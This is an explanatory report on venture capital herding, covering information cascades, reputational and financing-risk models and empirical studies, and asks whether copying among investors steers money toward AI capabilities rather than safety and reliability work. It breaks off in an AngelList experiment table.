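# Venture capital herding and its effect on which AI capabilities get built

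## How does venture capital work, and what does it mean to say that it herds?

Venture capital funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares, hoping that a few of those companies grow very large. Fewer than one new US firm in two hundred ever receives venture capital. Yet venture-backed companies account for nearly half of all US stock listings, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review of research on why venture funding rises and falls. The funding tends to come in waves. Investors crowded into electronics in the 1960s, personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, and internet companies at the end of the 1990s.

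The current wave of venture investment is in artificial intelligence. AI companies accounted for 82.7% of US venture deal value in the first nine months of 2026, according to the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade body (NVCA, 2026). Some people worry that investors who copy one another will fund new AI capabilities and leave too little money for the work that makes AI safe and reliable. Whether they are right depends partly on how venture funds operate and partly on what counts as copying.

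### How a fund works

Venture fund managers invest mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy individuals, known as the fund's limited partners, commit capital and leave the choice of companies to the managers. The managers usually charge "2 and 20", meaning a fee of 2% a year for salaries and running costs, plus 20% of any profit. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year (NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 2025).

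In a $100 million fund, ten years of fees at a constant 2% use up $20 million, which leaves $80 million to invest. To triple the limited partners' money, the managers have to sell those investments for $350 million. The profit on the original $100 million is then $250 million, of which the managers keep a fifth ($50 million), and the limited partners receive $300 million. The fund's investments, including those in companies that fail, therefore have to return on average more than four times what the fund put into them.

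The standard venture fund also has a life of ten years. According to Janeway and colleagues, managers call in the promised money over the first three to five years and, when they sell a holding, pass the proceeds to the limited partners instead of reinvesting them. Managers add new companies to the portfolio early on, and later money goes mostly to the holdings that are doing well. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute warns founders that the managers of a fund in its eighth year may prefer a quick sale to a long period of growth. The managers will also want to raise another fund, and limited partners deciding whether to join it have little to go on except past results.

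Managers get their money out through an exit, which is either a sale of the company to a larger one or a listing on the stock market. In its yearbook for 2025, NVCA (2026) counted 1,396 acquisitions of US venture-backed companies and only 49 listings. The acquisitions totaled $109.0 billion and the listings $105.2 billion, but fewer than one acquirer in seven published a price, so the true figure for acquisitions must be higher. Investors can also resell private shares to one another, but twenty startups accounted for 86.4% of that trade. The companies that listed did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round, the longest wait on record. At that pace, managers who buy shares in a fund's third year will not see a listing until about its eleventh, and many funds now run for more than ten years.

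Managers rarely give a startup all the money it will need at once. The company raises money in a series of funding rounds, each a sale of shares at a newly agreed price, and investors use the time between rounds to find out whether the idea works. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. An investor who funded it outright would lose $10 on average. Suppose, though, that a cheap test comes out well one time in ten, and that the project then has a 10% chance of success. The overall odds are still 1%, but an investor who waits for a good result spends $110 for an average payoff of $1,000, a gain of $890. Since a good result comes one time in ten, the project is worth pursuing if the test costs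 less than $89.

The investors who pay for the test are often not the ones who pay for what follows. Some funds specialize in the earliest rounds and others in the large late ones, and the handover, which Janeway and colleagues call "passing of the baton", often comes before the startup earns enough to cover its costs. An early investor therefore has to judge the company and guess what later investors will want to buy. If the guess is wrong, a sound startup can run out of money. This danger, called financing risk, gives venture investors a reason to care about one another's tastes that buyers of ordinary listed shares mostly lack.

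Venture capital depends on a small number of enormous successes. Kerr and colleagues studied US startups that first received early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. (They had to estimate the value of many failed or quietly sold companies, but the pattern held over a wide range of assumptions.) Investors can't reliably spot the winners beforehand. At one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion, the partners scored each company at the time of the first investment, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, which is close to no relation. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and had made 320 times its money by 2005. Bessemer, another well-regarded firm, turned down the chance to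 invest.

So a venture investor can be wrong about most companies and still do well, provided each could in principle become huge. A business certain to return one and a half times the investment does little for a fund that needs to quadruple its money.

Not all the money in venture deals is subject to these rules, however. NVCA estimates that between a quarter and a third of the money invested in US venture-backed companies in 2025 did not come through venture funds. Corporations, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds bought the shares directly, and deals with at least one such investor made up 83% of the year's total. A cloud-computing company that buys a stake in an AI developer has no ten-year fund life and no limited partners to answer to, and it may be hoping to win a customer. The design of venture funds can therefore explain only part of the rush of investment into AI.

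### Herding, and what only looks like it

Economists say that investors herd when they copy other investors' decisions, although their own information alone would have led them to decide differently. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which any crowd of investors is a herd. According to *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she finds that they stayed out. She also herds if she would have stayed out, but invests when she learns that others are investing.

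Half the passengers on a railway platform might suddenly walk to the next one because the loudspeaker announced a change. Each is then responding separately to the same fact, and would have moved even if alone on the platform. This is common-cause clustering. They might also move without any announcement, if two people walk over for reasons of their own, a few others assume those two know something, and the rest follow. This is herding. An observer who can't hear the loudspeaker sees the same thing in both cases.

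Bikhchandani and Sharma give a financial version, in which interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares at about the same time because shares have become less attractive to all of them. They call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, since everyone is making sensible use of public news. Real herding can go badly wrong. In their example, 100 investors are considering an emerging market, and 20 privately think it is a good investment while 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay away. But they decide one after another, and if the first few happen to be optimists, some of the pessimists will take this as evidence and invest, which persuades still more. Most of the 100 may end up in a market that most of them had judged to be a poor investment. This can happen even if every investor is rational, and models of herding include several reasons why a well-informed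 investor might follow the others.

It is hard to tell the two apart from the outside, and Bikhchandani and Sharma allow that it may sometimes be impossible. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized earlier empirical work for calling clustered trades herd behavior without ruling out a common reaction to public announcements, which could produce the same statistics.

The difficulty is worse for new technologies. Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 products, including automobiles, lasers, television and penicillin, that reached the market well before a formal venture capital industry existed. Each time, many new firms entered the market and most later disappeared. One explanation doesn't involve investors at all. Nobody knows at first what customers want, so many firms try slightly different versions, and when one design wins, the other firms close. A wave of similar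 startups followed by a crash could therefore come from either herding or ordinary learning.

The 82.7% figure for AI therefore doesn't show whether investors herd. They have all been able to watch the same products improve and the same companies gain customers, and this strong public signal could have led them to invest in AI independently. To show that investors herd, a researcher needs evidence that some of them would have put their money elsewhere if they had not seen what the others were doing.

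### Capability deployment and safety work

The other half of the worry concerns what the money buys. Capability deployment means building and selling AI systems that can do more, such as new models, robots and coding agents (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software). Cursor, a four-year-old startup, makes a tool that programmers use to have AI write and change their code. In the first half of 2026, the rocket company SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion, a price reported in GamesBeat's *SpaceX drives VC exits and IPO value to all-time record* (2026). Venture investors accept so many failures because they hope for deals of this size.

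"Safety" covers at least three different kinds of work, with different buyers.

- **AI security tools** protect AI systems and agents from attack, misuse and data leaks. Lakera Guard, for example, screens the text going into and out of a language model for planted instructions that try to hijack it. Companies buy such products much as they buy other security software.
- **Reliability tools** test, monitor or explain AI systems so that users can depend on them. LangSmith, from the company LangChain, records each step that an AI application takes and lets developers score its answers on test cases. The buyers are mostly the people building AI products.
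- **Alignment research** is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in California, has worked on how to train a model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. Much of this research has no direct customer.

Work on reliability, security and alignment overlaps with capability deployment. If a coding agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). If its developers use a reliability tool to find and fix the most common errors, and the rate per step rises to 99%, the agent will finish about 82% of the time and can do more than twice as much useful work. Better security also makes an agent more useful, since a company that trusts it not to leak data will let it into more of its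 systems. Alignment research can contribute to deployment too. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, helped to develop the method of training models on human judgments of their behavior, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

The total for "safety funding" depends a good deal on who classifies the companies. Counting LangSmith as safety rather than as software for building AI makes the total much larger. Startup totals also miss the safety work that large AI developers pay for from their general funds.

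### The claim in four links

The worry about venture capital and AI can now be stated as four linked claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections test them one by one.

1. **Venture investors herd.** They may instead be clustering, each having looked at the same evidence and reached the same view. AI safety might be just as short of money in that case, but persuading investors to think independently would do nothing to help.
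2. **The herd prefers fast deployment.** Investors who imitate one another have to be imitating something, and it need not be this. A fashion for AI security companies would also be a herd.
3. **Safety and reliability work is short of money as a result.** It may not be short at all, at least where there are paying customers. Or it may be short for a reason that has little to do with herding, as when nobody can sell the results of alignment research and so no venture fund, however independent its managers, would back it.
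4. **This changes what AI can do and how safely.** Large AI developers, governments and charities also pay for both kinds of work, and they may fill whatever gaps venture investors leave. The same systems might then arrive at about the same time with about the same safeguards, and the herd would have decided mainly who got rich from them.

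## Why would well-informed investors copy one another?

Since about 1990, economists have worked out several ways in which careful investors could copy one another for good reasons. These could explain why a venture partner who has met a startup's founders, tried the product and called several customers would set all of this aside because a rival fund has invested, which might otherwise seem a simple mistake.

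### Learning from other investors' choices

The most familiar reason for copying is that other investors may know something you don't. Banerjee (1992), in *A simple model of herd behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently modeled this kind of learning. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores her own information and follows the people who chose before her.

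In the simplest model, a startup is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors consider it one at a time, and each forms a private impression that is right with probability p (say 70%). Later investors can see whether earlier ones invested, but not their impressions. An investor who thinks the odds are even tosses a coin to decide.

In an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, the first three people to decide are Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own impression to go on, so anyone watching can infer it from her choice. Suppose she invests. If Bob also has a good impression, he invests. If his impression is bad, it cancels Ann's good one, and he tosses a coin.

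Now suppose Bob invests too. Carol knows that Ann liked the startup and that Bob probably did, although he may only have tossed a coin. With p at 70%, the two investments raise the chance that the startup is good to 75%. If Carol's own impression is bad, the chance falls to 57%, which is still better than even, so she invests anyway. Because she would have invested whatever her impression, the next investor, Dan, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he and everyone after him will also invest regardless of their own impressions.

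The cascade can easily go the wrong way. Suppose the startup is bad. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that Ann and Bob both get the wrong impression, and a 10.5% chance that Ann is wrong and Bob is right but the coin toss leads him to copy her. A wrong cascade therefore begins with Carol 19.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, a correct one begins 59.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases, Ann and Bob make opposite choices, and Carol is in the same position Ann was. Since the process repeats until a cascade forms, the probability that it is a wrong one is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. For any p, the probability is (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2 − 2p + 2p²).

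| How often a private impression is right | Chance of error for an investor deciding alone | Chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |

Copying is rational because each investor does a little better by it, but the group does much worse than it could. If 21 investors whose impressions were each right 70% of the time took a secret vote, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, and with more voters the chance of error would shrink toward zero. In a cascade, the chance of error stays at 25% however many people join. The outcome also depends heavily on the order in which investors happen to arrive. If two investors with favorable impressions come before two with unfavorable ones, everyone invests, but if the same four come in the opposite order, nobody does.

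Venture investors probably belong near the top of the table. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.1 between partners' early scores and eventual returns. In this two-outcome model, that corresponds roughly to an impression that is right 55% of the time, though real returns take many values. With impressions this weak, a startup that everyone has backed is good only 57% of the time. Yet the chance that ten investors decide without starting a cascade is less than one in a thousand.

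In Banerjee's model, people choose among many options, exactly one of which pays. Some people know nothing, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. Copying a predecessor's choice is better than picking something close to it, since a near miss earns nothing. This may be closer to venture capital, where the second-best company in a market is often worth far less than the best. The all-or-nothing payoff is essential to the herding. If people could adjust their choices by small amounts to match their beliefs, every choice would reveal a little of what the person knew, and the group would keep learning.

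Respected investors can make a crowd less reliable. Suppose that Ann decides first, and that her impressions are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob will defer to Ann whenever they disagree, and so will everyone after him, so the whole crowd acts on her impression and is right 71% of the time. If her impressions were no better than everyone else's, the crowd would be right 75% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call people in Ann's position fashion leaders. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

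Overconfidence, however, can help. If Bob slightly overrates his own judgment, he follows it when he disagrees with Ann, so Carol can tell exactly what he thought. With p at 70%, Bob's overconfidence raises the crowd's chance of being right from 75% to about 81%.

#### Why a little news can end a cascade

A cascade of a thousand investors contains no more information than a cascade of three. Everyone in it can work out that the evidence consists of Ann's impression and probably Bob's, and that the rest were following. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a critical report on the startup. Even if such reports are right only 58% of the time, and so are much less reliable than a private impression, the next investor will now follow her own impression instead of the crowd. Her choice gives the others new information, and they may stop investing.

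Regular public news makes crowds much more reliable. In a simulation by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, where each person's private signal was 75% likely to be right, the crowd had an 81% chance of being correct by the thousandth person without any public information. That chance rose to 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

Poor information at the very start can do harm, however, because it may set off a cascade before anyone has revealed a private view. The three economists suggest oat bran as an example. Early medical reports that it lowered cholesterol made it suddenly popular, a contradictory study killed the fad, and a later one found it moderately effective after all. (Shoppers who merely read the same headlines would have behaved in much the same way, so the case is only suggestive.)

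Private startups disclose much less information than listed companies, and investors wait years to learn how a company turned out. If venture investors fall into a wrong cascade, it could last a long time and then end abruptly.

### Protecting a reputation

Investors can also have reason to copy a colleague even when they learn nothing from the colleague's choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who invest other people's money and worry about how the job market judges their ability. It can be rational for these managers to ignore good private information and mimic one another, even though this is bad for society.

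In the model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers. An able manager's impression of an investment is informative, while a less able manager's is noise. Able managers tend to form the same impression because they are responding to the same facts, so they are wrong together when something unpredictable happens. A manager who disagreed with a colleague is therefore more likely to have been responding to noise.

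The lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) simplify the model to two managers, here called Ruth and Sam. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager is right 80% of the time, and that two able managers always have the same impression. Other managers do no better than a coin toss. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Ruth decides first, Sam sees her decision and makes his own, and later everyone learns how the investment did. If outsiders take both decisions as honest reports of what the managers thought, they will judge Sam as follows.

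| What happened | Chance that Sam is able, if able managers see the same thing | Chance that Sam is able, if able managers' impressions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and Ruth were both right | 65% | 62% |
| Sam was right and Ruth was wrong | 53% | 62% |
| Sam and Ruth were both wrong | 46% | 29% |
| Sam was wrong and Ruth was right | 13% | 29% |

Suppose Ruth has invested and Sam's private impression is bad. The two impressions cancel out, so Sam thinks the odds are even. If he invests, his reputation will end up at either 65% or 46%, an average of about 56%. If he declines, it will end up at either 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. So he invests. But outsiders who understand his situation will realize that he would have copied Ruth whatever his impression, and will learn nothing about him. His reputation stays at 50%, and nobody benefits from his private impression.

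This can cost the people whose money he manages. Suppose the investment makes $10 million if it is good and loses $15 million if it is bad. Ruth was right to invest because her good impression meant it had a 65% chance of being good, for an average gain of $1.25 million. Sam invests even though he knows that at even odds the same investment loses $2.5 million on average.

If Sam's and Ruth's impressions are independent, Sam's average reputation is 45% whether he invests or not, so he has no reason to copy her. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding of this kind required able managers to make correlated errors. Ten years later, in a comment that shared their paper's title, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this conclusion held only if good and bad investments were exactly equally likely beforehand. If the odds favor investing even slightly, Sam will follow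 Ruth into the investment despite their independent impressions, because agreeing with her is the best way to look right. The theory therefore applies more widely than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

Venture capital has some of the conditions that the theory requires. Limited partners often have to judge a manager before the current fund's investments have paid off, and a portfolio that resembles those of well-known firms is easy to defend. But managers in the model care only about their reputations, whereas venture managers also keep a fifth of the profit. Most venture investments also lose money, so one failed investment that no rival made is unlikely to disgrace a manager. Missing an enormous success that every rival backed may be more embarrassing. If limited partners judge managers this way, managers will feel more pressure to copy their rivals' investments than their refusals to invest.

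### Needing the next investor

An investor may be sure that a startup is good and still turn it down because its next round depends on other investors, a problem known as financing risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) begins with an email that Sequoia partner Douglas Leone sent to a colleague in October 2008, during the financial crisis. Leone wrote that his attitude was "batten down the hatches" and that any company with less than a year's cash was in trouble.

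In one model, a startup needs the same sum of money in every period until it fails or finds a buyer. Every investor is rational, and there is always enough capital for every worthwhile startup. Investors use a shared public signal to forecast whether others will fund the next round. The signal could be a change in growth forecasts for the industry or a rise in general uncertainty, and it can switch from favorable to unfavorable at any time. The startup's sale price also depends on the funding climate. Investors may therefore back a startup when they expect others to follow and reject the same startup when they don't. Because all investors reason this way, their forecast comes true.

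Investors could protect a startup by giving it all the money upfront, but they would lose the option to stop funding it after a bad result. A simplified numerical example shows why losing that option matters more for some companies than for others.

Suppose two startups each need $10 million now and another $10 million after a test. The conventional one has a 90% chance of passing, and would be worth $25 million after spending the second $10 million. The novel one has a 10% chance of passing, and would be worth $150 million at that point. If any company that passes is certain to get a second round, both are good investments, with average gains of $3.5 million and $4 million. If there is only a 70% chance that other investors will provide the second round, both lose money on average.

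Paying the full $20 million at once rescues the conventional startup, which now gains $2.5 million on average. The novel startup loses $5 million on average, because nine times out of ten the second $10 million goes to a company that has already failed its test. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reach the general version of this result: financing risk falls hardest on the most innovative companies, since the option to stop is worth most there. (A company that must raise money many times before it has anything to sell also faces the danger more often.)

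Hot markets may be better for innovation than most people think. When investors expect plenty of money to be available later, they can give a strange idea a small sum and see what happens. More of the companies will fail, but this may be because investors are trying more unproven things rather than being less careful. Very novel technologies may need a hot market to survive their early years.

This kind of coordination differs from a cascade because the investor does not assume that others know better. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, still count it as herding and compare it to joining Facebook, which has little point unless other people join. Coordination also fits the narrower definition of herding if an investor rejects a company only because she expects others to stay away.

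The need for later buyers can affect what investors choose to research. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) studies traders who must sell soon and therefore profit from learning what other informed traders are also learning. These traders may all study the same information even if it has nothing to do with what the asset is worth. Early venture investors usually can't sell soon, but they need later investors to like the company within a year or two, so they have a similar reason to concentrate on whatever those investors look at, such as fast-rising sales.

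Expectations about other investors can also make a single round misleading. Ban and Koren (2021), in *Mutual Insurance and Delegation in Sequential Fundraising*, analyze fundraising that succeeds only if enough people commit. In their opening example, a son's idea goes ahead only if both parents approve. Dad thinks it has a 45% chance of being good, and he would gain as much from a good idea as he would lose from a bad one. If the decision were his alone, he would refuse. But if Mom approves 70% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, his approval gives the project a 31.5% chance of going ahead and succeeding and only a 16.5% chance of going ahead and failing, so he says yes.

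In some versions of the model, early contributors agree regardless of their private views and leave the decision to the last few. Other investors may therefore learn very little about a startup from an early promise to join a venture round if that promise depends on others joining.

### Do private deals work like the models?

The simplest cascade model assumes that the cost of investing never changes, which is an important weakness when it is applied to financial markets. Shares on a stock exchange become more expensive when people buy them. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky analyzed this case in 1998 and found that price changes prevent herding if traders are uncertain only about what the asset is worth.

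The earlier example shows how a flexible price can prevent a cascade. Suppose that a share will be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, and that each trader's private impression is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 cents. Ann buys, other traders conclude that she has a good impression, and the price rises to 70 cents. If Bob's impression is bad, he thinks the share is worth 50 cents and won't buy at 70. If his impression is good, he thinks it is worth about 84 cents and buys. He acts on his own information either way, so no cascade starts. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews laboratory experiments in which flexible prices also seemed to discourage traders from herding.

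Herding becomes possible again when traders are uncertain about more than the asset's value. If they also don't know whether anything has happened to change that value, they can herd, although prices need not go far wrong. If they are also unsure how well informed other traders are, prices can be badly wrong for a short time. Venture investors have good reason to be unsure how well informed other investors are, since even a successful firm's scores predicted its returns poorly.

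A venture round also lacks much of the stock market's protection against copying. A startup usually agrees on a price with one lead investor, and the others who join the round pay the same price. The price therefore stays the same however popular the round becomes, as the simple cascade model assumes. It changes only at the next round, perhaps a year or more later, when an investor with doubts can decline because it is too high. Copying is therefore probably easier within a round than from one round to the next. Copying a theme should also be easy, because an investor can back a similar startup whose price does not yet reflect the theme's popularity.

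The price the lead investor agrees to pay may mostly reflect the opinion of the most enthusiastic bidder, because venture investors who think a private startup is overpriced can only stay away. In the stock market, a trader who thinks a company is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. This pushes the price down and lets other traders benefit from her opinion.

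When an investor turns down a startup, other investors may never hear about it. Companies announce the rounds they complete, but few investors publish the names of startups they rejected. In the cascade model everyone sees refusals as well as investments, so two of each would cancel out. A venture investor who sees two investments may be looking at a startup that twenty other firms rejected. A rational investor would allow for this, but she would have to guess how many firms had said no.

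Investors can sometimes infer that others have turned a startup down, for example from how long it has been looking for money. Doctors and patients make a similar inference about donated kidneys, which are offered to people on a waiting list in turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their 2021 review, describe research on US transplant records by Juanjuan Zhang, who found that patients judged a kidney to be worse if others had already refused it. As a result, kidneys went unused despite a severe shortage. A startup that several well-known firms have declined could go unfunded for the same reason, whatever its merits.

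Venture investors do talk to one another, however, and firms that invest together often compare what they have learned. If they shared everything they knew, no cascade could form, since each investor's information would reach the rest whatever she chose to do. But rivals for the same deal have reason to keep quiet, and even friendly investors tend to speak in crude terms, saying that a company is "hot" without giving a probability or their reasons. The 2021 review includes a model in which people report only which of two outcomes they think more likely, and cascades form in their stated opinions just as they do in their choices.

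Private deals therefore seem more open to copying than stock trades. This makes the theory plausible for venture capital, but only evidence from actual deals can show how often investors copy one another.

### How copying can turn into a boom

The cascade models describe people judging one opportunity in turn. In the AI boom, many investors are deciding at once about a whole technology, and they mostly see totals, such as the amount of money raised in a quarter. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models a situation closer to this one. A new technology of unknown productivity arrives, and entrepreneurs decide in each period whether to adopt it. Each has some private information and an imprecise view of how many others are adopting.

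Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's key assumption is that investors' private information contains a shared error, because people read the same news and market reports. Their example is a widely publicized benchmark test that makes a new technology look more promising than it is. Usually the shared error is small, and enthusiasm is a good sign that the technology is sound. Occasionally a poor technology arrives with misleadingly good reports, which they call a "false positive".

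A false positive can mislead a reasonable investor. Suppose that 40% of new technologies are good and that all of these get glowing reports, as do 10% of the poor ones. An investor who sees glowing reports should then think there is an 87% chance that the technology is good. She will usually be right, but she will also join other investors in backing poor technologies that happen to get glowing reports.

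The boom then grows by itself. Many entrepreneurs adopt the technology because of the reports, and others take the high rate of adoption as further evidence that it works, so more adopt in the next period and the evidence looks better still. Clustering that began with a common cause has become herding. Once nearly everyone is adopting regardless of private doubts, observers learn almost nothing new from the total, so the boom can last a long time.

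The boom ends without any bad news from outside. Adoption is high, but it keeps falling slightly short of what people would expect if the technology were really good, so they gradually become more suspicious. Eventually the most pessimistic entrepreneurs stop adopting it. Others begin to use their own information again, and people learn much more about the technology from the drop in adoption than they did from the boom. Confidence in the technology then collapses, and so does adoption.

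Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel also worked out what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do. Each adopter ignores how her choice affects what others can learn, so the planner would have fewer people adopt during the boom and more during the slump, to keep useful information flowing.

The two economists then put the mechanism into a model of the whole US economy and chose its settings to match the dot-com period, partly by using disagreement among professional forecasters to measure private information. The model produced a rise and fall in output, investment, consumption and hours worked that broadly resembled what happened. Rational herding could therefore have been enough to cause such a cycle, but the match doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in interest rates or overoptimism.

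The model is also about businesses adopting a technology, and venture investors face somewhat different choices. For instance, they can learn from the prices of later rounds, and they can't easily reverse an investment. A boom in the model doesn't have to end in a bust. When a good technology arrives, adoption rises for the same reasons and stays high, and early on the entrepreneurs can't tell whether the technology is good.

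## Do venture capitalists really herd?

In the early 1980s, venture investors backed nineteen makers of computer disk drives. They made two-thirds of those investments in 1982 and 1983, when the shares of listed computer hardware companies were soaring. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk drive company lost 68% of its value, and venture investors became very reluctant to fund computer hardware. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited?*, describe the episode as a case of too much money chasing one idea.

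The investment in disk drive makers looks like herding, but that is hard to prove. Industry sales had grown from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983. An investor who had never heard of the other eighteen companies could have backed a disk drive maker because of that growth, which would be common-cause clustering. Gompers and Lerner suggest that investors may also have misread the stock market. Shareholders seemed to value each company in a popular industry as if it had no competitors, and venture investors may have concluded from the high prices that there was room for more. In that case they would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

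The crash doesn't show whether venture capitalists herd, either. Janeway and colleagues describe a model by Pastor and Veronesi in which the share prices of new-technology companies soar and then collapse although everyone is rational. While only a few businesses use the technology, its failure would hurt little else, and investors can offset the risk with other holdings. Once the whole economy starts to adopt it, failure would hurt nearly everything, so investors want a higher return and will pay less for the shares. The model has a single representative decision-maker, so prices rise and crash in it without investors copying one another.

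Researchers have two main ways around this problem. One is to show investors the same startup and randomly choose which of them also learn who else has backed it. Any difference in interest must then come from that information. The other is to study times when money poured into venture funds for reasons unrelated to startups. If prospects alone determined what investors did, this extra money would change nothing. If it does change their behavior, something besides prospects matters, but competition between investors could explain the change as well as copying could.

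### Money that has nothing to do with startups

Venture funds often receive money for reasons unrelated to what startups currently offer. In 1979, the US Department of Labor clarified a rule that had kept pension funds out of venture capital, and a great deal of pension money followed. Limited partners also tend to commit more after good returns, although those returns usually come from investments made seven to ten years earlier. Changes in strategy also take effect slowly. Many limited partners wanted to cut back after the 1987 stock market crash, but the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989.

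A fall in the price of unrelated shares can reduce commitments to new venture funds, even if startups are as promising as before. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion and keeps 15% of it, or $150 million, in venture capital. Its other investments then lose a fifth of their value, falling to $680 million. The venture holdings stay on the books at about $150 million because startups' shares rarely trade and their recorded values are out of date. Venture capital now makes up 18% of the total, so the managers will have to commit less to new venture funds to get back to 15%.

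In *Money chasing deals?*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) tested whether inflows into venture funds affect the prices investors pay, using the valuations of more than 4,000 startups between 1987 and 1995. When commitments to venture funds doubled, valuations rose by between 7% and 20%, according to Janeway and colleagues. A $20 million valuation would therefore have risen to between $21.4 million and $24 million.

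Better startups might have both attracted more money and earned higher prices, so the two economists needed inflows that startups had not caused. They used money going into leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with borrowed money. Limited partners often raise their commitments to buyout and venture funds together, but buyouts can become popular without startups improving. The effect of inflows on valuations remained, and it was largest in the states with the most venture capital activity.

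This is good evidence that prices depend partly on how much money investors have to spend. It isn't evidence of copying, because bidders at an auction also pay more when they all have more money, even if none of them cares what the others think.

Some evidence suggests that startups suffer when their investors get into trouble elsewhere. Townsend found that venture firms heavily invested in information technology during the dot-com bubble were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. A drug developer could thus lose its funding because its investors had invested too heavily in internet companies, a problem close to financing risk.

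Early investors' dependence on later ones may also make their choices more alike. Since 2014, the money available for very large late rounds has grown enormously. Janeway and colleagues, citing research by Bernstein and others, report that the number of startups receiving early-stage money fell, and that it fell most in the industries where the most late-stage money arrived. One might have expected early investors to try more startups, because the survivors would find it easier to raise money later.

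The researchers' explanation is that a venture firm's partners can look after only so many companies, so when a late-stage fund grows, they write bigger checks instead of more of them. The few companies that get these checks gain a huge advantage over their competitors. Early investors then do best by joining together behind startups that already show promise, rather than backing many companies with different approaches. This explanation of coordination is plausible, but late-stage investors may also have preferred industries where a few companies had already pulled ahead, which would produce much the same pattern. Extra money also doesn't always narrow the field. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors back riskier and more innovative startups in hot markets.

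### Who responds when an industry becomes popular?

Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein studied venture investments made between 1975 and 1998. When stock market signals made an industry look more attractive, the investors with the most experience in that industry invested more, and their investments performed no worse as a result. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if copying drove most investment in popular industries, because the people rushing in would then probably have little knowledge of their own, and their investments would do worse.

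This is the best evidence that clustering has common causes, because specialists are the most likely to notice a real opportunity and know how to act on it. But earlier work by Lerner found that experienced venture investors are particularly good at taking companies public when share prices are at their peak. If they can sell before a fashion ends, their investments may do well even if the companies do not, and the people who bought the shares will bear the loss. The data also stop in 1998, before the dot-com boom reached its height.

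Newer investors seem to do less well. Kaplan and Schoar found that more venture funds start in good times and that lower returns tend to follow. Perhaps the newcomers are following the specialists into popular industries, but they could also be making bad decisions on their own or paying too much.

### A randomized experiment

The most direct test of copying comes from AngelList, a website where startups look for money from angel investors, who are mostly individuals investing on their own account. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran the experiment there over eight weeks in the summer of 2013. (Laws worked for AngelList.)

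AngelList regularly emailed its members about startups that were raising money. Each email described the company's idea, how much it wanted to raise, and how much it had raised so far. It could also cover the founders' backgrounds, the current investors, and the startup's "traction", meaning its sales or growth in users. AngelList included each of these three items only if it was impressive enough, for example if the founders had studied at Stanford or worked at Google. Members knew this, so they would take a missing item to mean there was nothing special to report.

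The researchers randomly left out some of the items AngelList would have included. They sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors, and nobody received two versions of an email about the same startup. Recipients opened 8,189 of the emails and clicked through to the company's full profile in 16.5% of those. The middle column of the table below shows how many percentage points each item added to this rate. The last column shows the estimates the researchers would have reached using only the emails AngelList would have sent anyway.

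| Item in the email | Effect in the randomized experiment | Estimate without randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' backgrounds | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Sales or user growth | 1.6 points (may be chance) | 3.7 points (weak evidence) |
| Current investors | 1.0 point (may be chance) | 1.3 points (may be chance) |

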